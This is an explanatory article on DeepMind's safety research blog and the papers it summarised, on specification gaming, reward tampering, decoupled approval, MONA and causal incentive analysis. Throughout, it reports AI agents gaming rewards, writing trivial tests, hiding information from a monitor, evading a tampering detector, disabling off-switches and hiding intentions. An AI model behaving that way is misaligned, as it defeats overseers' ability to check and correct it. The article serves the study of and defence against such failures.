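# The DeepMind Safety Research blog on Medium

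## How the blog works and the framework it began with

DeepMind Safety Research is a blog on the publishing platform Medium. Safety researchers at DeepMind, the Google-owned laboratory that became Google DeepMind in 2023, have used it since September 2018 to summarise their technical papers for people who follow the subject but have little time. Most of the work concerns alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want.

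In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The reward function is the rule that computes this number, and the policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. A programmer can write the reward function for a board game by hand, but nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a well-tidied room, so researchers often train a second network, a reward model, on human judgements of behaviour and use its output as the reward. In both cases the agent learns from the reward and has no direct access to what people want it to do.

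### The opening post

Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind safety researcher who posts as Vika, announced the blog's launch on 27 September 2018 in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018). The announcement appeared on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked sites where alignment researchers publish and debate. Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini wrote the blog's first post. They sorted technical safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance, and said future posts would broadly fit these categories, though they expected the team's views to change.

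CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, has since used the same three categories in a brief for policymakers. The brief defines specification as whether a system's behaviour matches its designer's intentions, robustness as the system's ability to stay within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings, and assurance as human operators' ability to analyse and understand it. A delivery robot that drove over flowerbeds because its designers rewarded only speed would have a specification problem. If it drove well until the first snowfall, it would have a robustness problem, and if nobody could work out afterwards why it swerved, the engineers would lack assurance.

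Ortega and Maini also drew a finer distinction, between three kinds of specification, which has probably proved the more useful of the two. The ideal specification is what the designer has in mind. The design specification is what the designer implements, such as a reward function. The revealed specification is the objective an observer would infer from watching the finished system. An alignment problem exists when the revealed specification differs from the ideal one, and including the design specification lets an engineer ask where the difference arose.

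OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a good test case, an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people would give the ideal specification as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game, however, awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal, so they used it as the design specification. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

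Someone who had never heard of boat races would conclude from the boat's behavior that the objective was to hit as many targets as possible. The revealed specification therefore matches the design specification very well, and the mismatch is between the ideal and design specifications. More training on the same score would at best make the boat better at circling to hit targets. Clark and Amodei instead proposed having the agent learn from demonstrations by human players, human feedback on its runs, or a "common sense" reward inferred from many similar games. They added that an inferred reward could also go wrong. An agent trained on racing games where leaving the road has minor consequences might treat it as minor in a setting where the consequences are serious.

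A gap can also open between the design and the agent's revealed behaviour. In the game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin at the end of each level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent avoided obstacles as skilfully as before but ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward was correct, but the agent had learned a different goal that happened to earn the same reward during training. Alignment researchers now often use "outer alignment" for a match between ideal and design, and "inner alignment" for a match between design and revealed behaviour.

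Google DeepMind (2020) later retold the boat story on its own website, describing the points as a shaping reward, a bonus that designers give along the way because the final outcome alone offers too little to learn from. Shaping can change which policy is best unless the bonus is potential-based. Roughly, this means that every position has a fixed value and each move earns the change in value, so a boat that circles back to its starting point gains nothing. In OpenAI's original account, the points were the game's own score. Both versions show a gap between the ideal and design specifications. The practical lesson of DeepMind's version is to avoid a badly built bonus, while the lesson of OpenAI's is to check a ready-made measure before using it.

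### An earlier version, in grids

Part of the framework predates the blog by about a year. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which Ortega co-authored, had already divided safety problems into specification and robustness. The paper introduced small test environments covering eight problems. Each environment is a grid of at most ten by ten cells, in which the agent moves one cell at a time. In several of the grids, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal cell and loses one point per step.

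This visible reward function is $R$. Each environment also has a performance function, $R^*$, which scores what the designers really want and which the agent never observes. The definitions follow directly:

- if $R = R^*$, the environment poses a robustness problem;
- if $R \neq R^*$, it poses a specification problem.

In one of the specification grids, a box stands between the agent and the goal. On the quickest route, the agent pushes the box down to a place where it cannot retrieve it. On a longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and can still put it back. $R$ counts only the steps and the goal, so the quick route scores higher. $R^*$ also subtracts 5 points for a box stuck against a wall and 10 for a box in a corner.

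Leike and colleagues ran two learning algorithms of the day, A2C and Rainbow, on the whole set. With some tuning, both became good at collecting the visible reward, but both did poorly on $R^*$ in the specification grids. Neither algorithm has any mechanism for guessing at an unseen objective, and the researchers expected the failure. They conceded that grading an agent on a function it cannot observe may seem unfair, but argued that agents are likely to face this situation in safety-critical deployments. They also argued that an algorithm could still find the right solution from a faulty reward, for example through a general tendency to avoid irreversible actions.

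Outside a gridworld, nobody has $R^*$ written down. It exists only in what the designer would want, so checking whether $R$ equals $R^*$ works only for toy problems. Ortega and Maini's vocabulary is less precise but applies more widely. Their ideal specification corresponds to $R^*$ and their design specification to $R$. They added the revealed specification, which an observer can at least try to estimate for a real system. They also added assurance, which includes interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network. Leike and colleagues had left interpretability out because they found it hard to turn into a grid puzzle.

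### Uptake

There is some evidence that others adopted the framework, but not much. Inside DeepMind, *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) uses Ortega and Maini's terms to define misspecification as the gap between the ideal and design specifications. It also extends "specification" to cover the training environment and the training algorithm as well as the reward function. On that broader definition, the CoinRun failure counts as misspecification, because placing the coin at the end of every level was a designer's mistake. If the design specification includes only the reward function, the design was fine and the agent generalised badly. The framework's three-way split does not settle which reading is right.

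Analysts at CSET also used the post when they mapped AI safety as a research field. They grouped papers into clusters by citation links and looked for clusters relevant to safety, which they divided into robustness, interpretability and reward learning. In a footnote, they attribute this breakdown partly to Ortega and Maini's post and partly to a list of example topics for an AI fellowship run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Robustness is unchanged from the post. Interpretability covers part of assurance, and reward learning is one family of methods for closing the gap between ideal and design, in which the system learns what its objective should be. The substitution makes sense for a literature search, since researchers label their papers by method more often than by the kind of failure they hope to prevent.

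*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides one area of research into specifying the desired behaviour, designing a system that meets the specification, and verifying that it does. This structure resembles the blog's original framework, but the resemblance alone is little evidence that the blog influenced it. The paper attributes the structure to classic safety engineering, and a shared origin there explains the resemblance at least as well.

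Google DeepMind's own plan now starts from somewhere else. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, deal with severe harms from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. They distinguish four areas of risk:

| Area | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user instructs the system to cause harm | Helping a hacker attack critical infrastructure |
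| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend | Confident answers that pass human scrutiny, though the system knows they are wrong |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing it | An agent running a power grid overloads a line that needed maintenance |
| Structural risks | Harm arises from many people, organisations or AI systems interacting | No single party is at fault |

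Ortega and Maini asked which property a system lacks, while Shah and colleagues ask who, if anyone, has bad intent, because the answer determines which defences are worth building. They propose to counter malicious users by restricting access to dangerous capabilities and attacking their own safeguards to find weaknesses. For misaligned models, they propose better oversight during training and, in case training fails, the precautions a company would take against an untrusted insider. They set aside mistakes because ordinary engineering practice such as testing should handle most of them, and structural risks because these often call for new norms or institutions. Misuse, one of their two priorities, had no heading of its own in the 2018 framework. The older concerns now appear under these priorities as techniques, namely robust training, interpretability and monitoring.

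The framework describes its four areas as "not a categorization" because they overlap and leave things out. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy its own weights out of the lab.

### Paper, summary, forum

The lab published its 2025 plan as a full paper, a short article on its own website, and a forum post that consisted mostly of the paper's extended abstract. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the website article, uses "accidents" where the paper uses "mistakes". More importantly, it drops the word "knowingly" from the definition of misalignment, which becomes the pursuit of a goal that differs from human intentions. The boat in the lagoon was misaligned by that definition, but under the paper's definition the answer depends on whether the agent knew that its designers wanted something else. That seems doubtful for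 a game-playing agent of 2016, even though Shah and colleagues use "know" in a very broad sense.

Smaller results go to Medium, and people at the lab have disagreed about whom those summaries serve. The subject came up when OpenAI launched its alignment research blog on 1 December 2025. OpenAI's *Hello World* introduces that blog as a lab notebook for work that is too early for a paper. In the comments under the LessWrong announcement, a researcher who co-wrote the paper on MONA (a training method that limits how far ahead an agent optimises) compared Google DeepMind's Medium blog unfavourably with OpenAI's. The researcher thought the Medium blog was much more for laypeople and mostly shared papers as they came out, with little informal research. The researcher suggested that the lab should perhaps start something like OpenAI's notebook, if researchers' time and Google's publication rules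 allowed.

A colleague at Google DeepMind replied that the Medium blog is for safety researchers who will not read a full paper. The colleague cited a post that spends only one sentence explaining scheming (an AI system covertly working against its developers) before turning to the research, which is too little explanation for laypeople. The colleague added that informal work goes straight to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and that a separate site would mainly attach the company's brand to it, which would attract readers even if the research were weak.

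The MONA co-author withdrew the suggestion and explained that it came from that one paper, for which the team had planned two write-ups, one for LessWrong and one for Medium that assumed less knowledge of the field. The colleague agreed about that case and described its Medium audience as machine learning researchers with some interest in safety. The intended reader varies from post to post, but is usually a technical person who isn't one of the few who read the forums daily.

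In an August 2022 forum post, eight members of the alignment team rated their agreement with each of Eliezer Yudkowsky's roughly forty arguments that AGI will by default end in catastrophe, and added anonymous comments. They largely accepted that training on a correct objective does not guarantee a system that pursues it, but largely rejected the claim that survival requires a "pivotal act", a drastic one-off move by a few people to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. They were split on whether the world could cooperate to avoid building AGI. They also noted that a single score was inadequate because people often agreed with an argument as stated but not with its implications for risk. *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022) collects this and related posts.

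In March 2023 the team shared slides on its strategy. They described the most likely route to disaster as a mix of specification gaming, where a system exploits flaws in its stated objective, and the kind of failure seen in CoinRun, which together produce a system that seeks power and hides that it is doing so. The team changed the post's title after some readers mistook the slides for all it had to say about an alignment plan. Both posts carried a disclaimer that the views were not DeepMind's, and neither would probably have run as a paper summary on a blog that bears the company's name.

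This habit continued as the team grew. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) recapped recent work for the Alignment Forum community. In the discussion below the post, a team member put the headcount at between 30 and 50, depending on where one draws the team's boundaries.

The team published its next recap in July 2026 on a new Substack newsletter under its own name. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still recommend the 2025 paper as the best statement of the team's overall vision, but they report that the team no longer avoids problems that are current priorities for Gemini, Google's family of AI models. It used to consider those problems poor analogies for future risks. It now works closely with the Gemini teams to get safety measures into production, because it thinks today's models are probably similar enough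 to the ones that will speed up AI research. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) admit that focusing on future systems likely made the team late to useful work on present ones. They cross-posted both pieces to the Alignment Forum, and neither piece discusses the future of the Medium blog.

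## Rewards that agents exploit or tamper with

DeepMind researchers had collected about 60 such cases, including the circling boat, by April 2020, when Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) published *Specification gaming*. They define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. A student who copies a classmate's homework to get the right answers does the same thing.

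The post's main example is a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. According to the post, the agent's reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent flipped the block over. A LessWrong reader asked why it had not put the block upside down on top of the blue one, which would have raised the face further. Krakovna replied that the post's wording was misleading. The agent got a fixed bonus for grasping the block with its bottom face above 3 cm, so extra height added no reward and flipping the block was the easiest way to get the bonus.

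The post uses the Lego block to show how easily a designer can leave something out when describing an outcome. After the correction, the example looks at least as much like bad reward shaping, which is how the post explains the boat. In other cases, the people judging an agent's behaviour can be wrong about it. One simulated hand learned to hover between an object and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the object. Agents can also exploit bugs in a simulator, as when a simulated walker hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues argue that such bugs matter outside simulators too, because designers always make assumptions they haven't noticed. The designers of a traffic system, for instance, might assume that the routing software has no security holes.

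An agent may also be able to change its objective. Reward functions are stored on computers and preferences are in people's heads, and an agent acting in the real world can potentially influence both. For example, a navigation system could please its users by giving good directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. Reward tampering means changing the process that produces the reward or feedback instead of doing the task.

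The post ends with three challenges: capturing the human concept of a task, avoiding mistaken assumptions about the domain, and preventing tampering. Another LessWrong reader found this breakdown arbitrary and asked why anyone who had faithfully captured the concept would need to worry about the other two. Krakovna answered that capturing the concept belongs to the design specification, and that even a reward function that is perfect on paper needs an implementation, which can rest on false assumptions or be open to tampering. She added that the post was an introduction for machine learning researchers and did not aim at a principled breakdown. I think her answer meets the objection only if "capturing the concept" means just writing down the right function.

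Better training algorithms make the problem worse because they can quickly find intricate loopholes that a weak algorithm may never find. The same ability produces good surprises, such as Move 37, a move no human expert expected, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Krakovna and colleagues put Move 37 and the flipped block on one spectrum and say they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart.

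Language models game specifications too. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to solve programming problems in two turns. The model first wrote test cases and earned reward if they were valid and correct. It then wrote code and earned reward for passing its own tests. The reward did not depend on how well the tests covered the problem, and the model learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, which made them trivial to pass. Its reward went up, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary products.

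Farquhar and colleagues call this behaviour "reward hacking". Citing the 2020 post, they define it as getting a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. They use the term to include tampering and sycophancy, where a chatbot tells users what they want to hear because people rate such answers highly.

### Learning rewards and limiting side effects

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed reward models as a general way to make agents follow their users' intentions. They assumed that for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. If so, a person can train an agent to do things that the person could not do.

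Some outcomes are too complex for a person to judge alone. In recursive reward modelling, the user trains assistants on narrower tasks and uses them to help judge the next agent. For an agent that writes fantasy novels, the assistants might summarise the plot, check the grammar and track how the characters develop. If none of them checks some aspect of the novel, the agent may handle that aspect arbitrarily. Leike and colleagues also left open whether the assistants' mistakes would grow from one level to the next.

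Agents can also exploit learned rewards. In an Atari experiment that Leike and colleagues reproduce, researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The reward model's estimate of performance kept rising while the actual game score plummeted. If the user keeps giving feedback during training, the reward model can learn from such exploits. Such feedback doesn't help much against an agent that corrupts it or the code computing the reward. Secure software and hardware are more likely to help there.

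The blog also describes EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which measures how far apart two reward functions are without training an agent on either. It removes potential-based shaping, which cannot change the best policy, and then checks how closely the remaining rewards correlate over a chosen set of moves. Two functions that differ only in such shaping or positive scaling have a distance of zero. The result depends on which moves are chosen, so if none of them include the lagoon, the CoastRunners score could look like a good measure of racing. EPIC also needs a trusted reward function to compare against, which designers often lack.

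Leike and colleagues had pointed out that an agent must learn about dangerous states without visiting them. A cooking robot, for example, should not have to poison someone to learn that poison is bad. ReQueST addresses this problem by learning a simulator from recorded behaviour, generating hypothetical behaviour in it and asking people for feedback on the results. The reward model can then learn from simulated accidents, provided that the simulator is accurate enough about situations the recordings may barely cover.

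Designers can also keep the task reward and subtract a penalty for side effects, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) did in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}),$$

where $d$ measures how far the actual state $s_{t+1}$ deviates from a baseline state $s'_{t+1}$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

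The obvious baseline, the agent's starting state, gives the agent a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent takes it off the belt. Using the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted as the baseline instead solves this problem but creates another. When the task is to rescue a vase from the belt, the vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. The agent therefore collects its reward for rescuing the vase, then puts it back on the belt to break.

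Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent then incurs the penalty for each action once and gains nothing by undoing the action later. To catch delayed effects, they also project both states forward, assuming the agent does nothing more.

The measure of deviation matters as well. Relative reachability is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

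$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big).$$

Here $R(x;y)$ is how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$, and $\mathcal S$ is the set of all states. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, fails in the box grid from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. It gives the maximum penalty for pushing the box in either direction, because even after moving the box back the agent ends up on the wrong side of it. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for pushing the box into the corner, since a box stuck there makes many more states unreachable.

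With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability worked well in the sushi, vase and box grids. But the exact calculation covers every pair of states, which is impractical in much larger environments. Doing nothing is also a poor baseline for some tasks. If a car on a winding road would crash without steering, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in it, because the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway.

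### Decoupled approval

Suppose a personal assistant learns from satisfaction scores that its user enters in a file. If the assistant rewrites the file, it sees perfect scores whatever the user thinks. In their blog post *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter proposed that an agent should evaluate its plans with its current reward function, not the one it would have after tampering. Rohin Shah, writing in a personal capacity in the Alignment Newsletter, explained that this is difficult in practice because the assistant would have to ask the user before rewriting the file, and nobody can answer questions about every action.

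Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) offered a way round this in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. They start from approval feedback, in which an overseer scores how good an action is, including its expected consequences. Because the score includes those consequences, training can be myopic, meaning that it adjusts each action only according to its immediate score. The agent then gains nothing by setting up a chance to tamper later. But it still gains by tampering with the immediate score, because in ordinary training that score is collected after the action has had a chance to change it.

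Decoupling removes that incentive. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer to score the other, called the query action. Training uses the score only to make the query action more or less likely.

Suppose approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, and tampering adds 10 to any score. In ordinary training, the agent receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Suppose instead that a decoupled agent tampers half the time. A query about working returns 1 when the agent works and 11 when it tampers, for an average of 6. A query about tampering returns 0 or 10, for an average of 5. Working scores higher by 1, the same difference as in true approval. If the agent tampered nine times out of ten, the averages would be 10 and 9, and the difference would still be 1.

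The general argument is short. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the true approval of query $k$ in state $s$, and let $c$ be the amount that the executed action adds to the score. A policy-gradient algorithm multiplies the observed score by $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)$, the direction in which the policy's parameters $\theta$ must move to make $k$ more likely. The expected update is

$$\mathbb E[(\delta(s,k)+c)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)]=\mathbb E[\delta(s,k)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)]+\mathbb E[c]\,\mathbb E[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)].$$

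The term with $c$ splits into a product because the agent drew its executed action independently of the query. The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all possible queries must sum to one. Increases and decreases therefore cancel on average, leaving only true approval. In ordinary training the query is the executed action, so $c$ depends on $k$ and the term does not split.

The proof assumes that tampering shifts the scores of all queries equally, which Uesato and colleagues think is too strong an assumption for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandising actions, which raise the score specifically for queries about themselves. If tampering in the example adds 10 only to queries about tampering, an agent that tampers with probability $p$ sees an average of $10p$ for tampering and 1 for working. Training then favours tampering when $p$ is above 0.1 and working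 when $p$ is below 0.1. This fits the researchers' suggestion that the method may still work despite such actions if the agent rarely tries them.

The overseer only has to see that rewriting the file doesn't help with the task, not recognise it as tampering. But the agent may have to try tampering before training can discourage it. The Alignment Newsletter noted that this is a problem if a single attempt does permanent damage, such as by rewriting the reward function's source code.

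Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world, which *REALab* (2020) describes. REALab stores feedback in physical objects. The distance between two blocks encodes a number, so an agent that pushes or throws a block changes the feedback it receives. In the Unlock Door task, small apples are worth 1 point each and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

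| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |

Q-learning, the other algorithm in the table, estimates the value of each action instead of adjusting the policy directly. The agent with secure rewards had no reason to tamper, so its 6 percent probably comes from accidental contact with the blocks. The decoupled policy-gradient agent matched that figure. Most of the improvement over standard training came with myopic approval, before decoupling was added. Agents with ordinary approval collected apples as intended, but threw a block if they happened to come across one.

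The results are averages over two training runs. Returns varied by less than 1 between runs, so the gap between 13.4 and 13.7 means little. Tampering rates varied by less than 3 percent, except for standard reinforcement learning, where they varied by 20 percent across three runs. The approval came from a network that the researchers trained with access to the true rewards. A human overseer would make more mistakes and have to imagine the results of actions the agent never took.

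The researchers also added a tampering detector to standard training. The detector had caught every tampering episode by a separate agent, but the agent that trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time. That agent tampered in 84 percent of episodes and escaped detection in 46 percent.

### MONA

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It keeps the approval and the short horizon but has no separate query. An ordinary agent chooses actions to maximise its immediate reward plus the rewards it expects later. A MONA agent maximises only

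$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see the value of each step in advance.

In the programming task, this means that the reward for passing tests in the second turn doesn't affect how the model learns to write them in the first. Farquhar and colleagues gave MONA and ordinary training the same rewards. Over ten runs of each, the MONA models earned less measured reward but wrote better code according to the separate tests.

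A second experiment used made-up loan applications. The model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but in the data nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and more doubtfully for an English one. Changing only the nationality greatly reduced this model's score but made little difference to the MONA model, which did about as well as possible without using nationality.

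This is good evidence of hidden coordination between the two steps, but weaker evidence that the monitor caused it. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, and the model still hid the information even though it got more reward for mentioning nationality. They think the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before this training.

The third environment is a gridworld where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects the box going in. An agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera with a box and then pushes both boxes in for a double reward. The MONA agent didn't learn this trick, but the trick became more likely as the researchers lengthened the horizon. When they made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well.

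Approval must also come from a prediction rather than from observing what happens next. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval on the decisions a frozen copy of the model made after reading each summary. The agent learned to influence the copy through the summary's tone, and nationality affected the decisions again.

MONA probably reduces performance. A MONA agent would struggle to learn something like AlphaGo's Move 37, because an overseer who can't see why a move is good won't approve it. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose failures developers could usually notice and fix. They intended it for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate reliably.

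MONA also does not prevent gaming within a single step. In the second turn of the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, and a chatbot can flatter a user in one reply. Shorter steps make such behaviour easier to spot, but MONA still relies on the overseer to spot it. Shah and Farquhar list MONA under amplified oversight, which uses AI help to judge work that people could not judge alone, and describe it as an alternative to the team's usual aim of strengthening the overseer.

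## Causal accounts of agents and their goals

Decoupled approval and MONA both remove an incentive by breaking a link between an agent's actions and its score. A causal influence diagram shows such links, so a designer can look for unwanted incentives before training the agent. Decision analysts have long used influence diagrams to help people make good decisions. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), DeepMind researchers gave every arrow a causal meaning and used the diagrams to predict what a trained system would try to influence.

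### Diagrams of incentives

A chance node stands for some fact about the world, a decision node for the agent's choice, and a utility node for the score that the agent maximises. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly influences the second. An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when it chooses.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, apply this to a recommender system that chooses posts to get clicks. Before choosing, the system consults a model of the user's original opinions. Its choice then affects clicks by two routes:

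- posts → clicks, because some posts suit the user better than others;
- posts → influenced opinions → clicks, because posts change what the user thinks, and so what the user will click on next.

The designers want the system to use the direct route only. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if it can change its expected score by way of $X$. Formally, for every optimal policy there must be some decision $d$ such that

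$$\mathbb E[U_{X_d}\mid o]\neq\mathbb E[U\mid o],$$

where $U$ is the score and $o$ is what the agent observes. $U_{X_d}$ is the score the agent would get if $X$ took the value that $d$ produces while the agent's decision otherwise had its usual effects. In the recommender, that means clicks on the usual posts by a user whose opinions some other posts had shaped.

The diagram is enough to check for this incentive, without any numbers. A diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to the utility. The user's influenced opinions lie on such a path, but their original opinions don't, because they affect clicks but no arrow leads to them from the decision. The 2019 definition was looser, and *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020) criticised it for including events that an agent cannot feasibly bring about.

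The test is more useful for ruling out an incentive in a design than for confirming one. No choice of numbers can create the incentive if there is no path, but a path shows only that some choice of numbers would create it, and the real numbers may not.

Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the path by scoring the system on clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the original user. The user's influenced opinions then have no arrow to the score. The posts may still change those opinions as a side effect, but this does not raise the system's score. Several proposed remedies for reward tampering also work by cutting a causal link.

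The diagram describes an optimal policy for the stated objective. It doesn't show the relative strength of incentives, or whether a particular network has learned to act on any of them. The training algorithm matters too. In *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, a post from the blog, Everitt, Carey and colleagues consider agents whose users can override their actions or switch them off. Evolutionary methods, which keep whatever policy scores best overall, produced agents that both disabled the off-switch and hid their intentions. Q-learning produced agents that did neither, because it updates as if the agent will take the best action next without interference. A variant of SARSA, an algorithm that learns from the actions actually carried out, produced agents that disabled the switch but didn't hide their intentions. Gridworld experiments confirmed these predictions.

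### Finding the agent

Whoever draws a causal diagram has to choose which nodes represent decisions, and a mistake can make the analysis wrong. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experimental test for agents, which it defines as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent by this definition, because it would not adapt if someone widened the pipe.

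Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy and it slips the wrong way 25 percent of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.7,$$

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. The experimenter now puts the cheese on the right only 10 percent of the time and gives the mouse enough trials to notice. The two probabilities swap and the mouse starts going left. It would also switch if the ice became so bad that it slipped 75 percent of the time. These responses identify the choice of direction as a decision.

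*Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a further experiment that separates the mouse's goal from its means. The experimenter stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets cheese. The mouse then stops responding to the ice, so its position was only a means. The cheese leads to nothing else in the diagram, so the mouse must be responding to the cheese itself.

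An ordinary thermostat fails the test because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues count reinforcement learning as an agent but generally not the frozen policy it produces. This view of frozen policies fits a game-playing network better than a current language model, which can often change its plan when a prompt describes new consequences.

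The test also exposed a weakness in the proposed recommender. If the company trains its click predictor on data from users whom recommendations have already influenced, a change in how users react to posts would change the predictor, and therefore the recommender's policy. By the 2022 definition, the recommender is then influencing people in a goal-directed way, even though its diagram has no path through their opinions. Everitt and colleagues had asked for a predictor free of such effects, such as one trained on posts shown individually, but the same diagram fits both predictors. Kenton and colleagues, who include Everitt, concluded that the path test is reliable only if the rules governing the non-decision nodes don't depend on one another in this way.

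The procedure can also fail by merging a person and a robot into one agent when they share the same goal. It cannot choose which variables to include, and a node that looks like a decision in one diagram may not look like one in a more detailed diagram.

### What a capable agent must know

An agent that adapts to changes presumably has some knowledge of how its environment works. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a version of this for agents that make optimal decisions under a large enough set of changes to their environment. An observer can reconstruct from such an agent's decisions which variables influence which, and with what probabilities. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the agent's shortfall.

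The proof looks for points where the best decision flips. In simplified form, let $\Delta(\sigma)$ be the difference in expected score between two decisions after a change $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ happens with probability $q$ and another change $\sigma'$ happens otherwise, the best decision flips when

$$q\,\Delta(\sigma)+(1-q)\,\Delta(\sigma')=0.$$

The observer can pick a $\sigma'$ that fixes every relevant variable, so $\Delta(\sigma')$ follows from the known scoring rule. The observer can then calculate $\Delta(\sigma)$ from the flipping point, and fill in the model by repeating this with other changes.

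The agent must cope with changes to every variable that affects its score, which is a demanding requirement. The theorem also covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as a doctor sorting patients by risk, although Richens and Everitt expect they could relax this restriction. They assume that the agent knows which change has occurred. This assumption makes the result stronger, because an agent that must work out the change itself needs at least as much knowledge.

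Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, allowed actions to affect the environment and varied the agent's goals instead. Their environment is finite and fully visible, its rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives goals with up to $n$ successive parts and achieves each goal with at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability. An observer who sees only its choices can then estimate $P$, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

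$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For an action that works half the time, with $\delta=0.1$, the bound is about 0.075 when $n=101$ and 0.024 when $n=1001$.

The method is to offer the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot can open a sticky door on 70 percent of attempts. The observer asks it either to press a red button and then succeed on at most $k$ of 100 attempts, or to press a blue button and then succeed on more than $k$. A capable robot presses blue when $k$ is small and switches to red near $k=70$.

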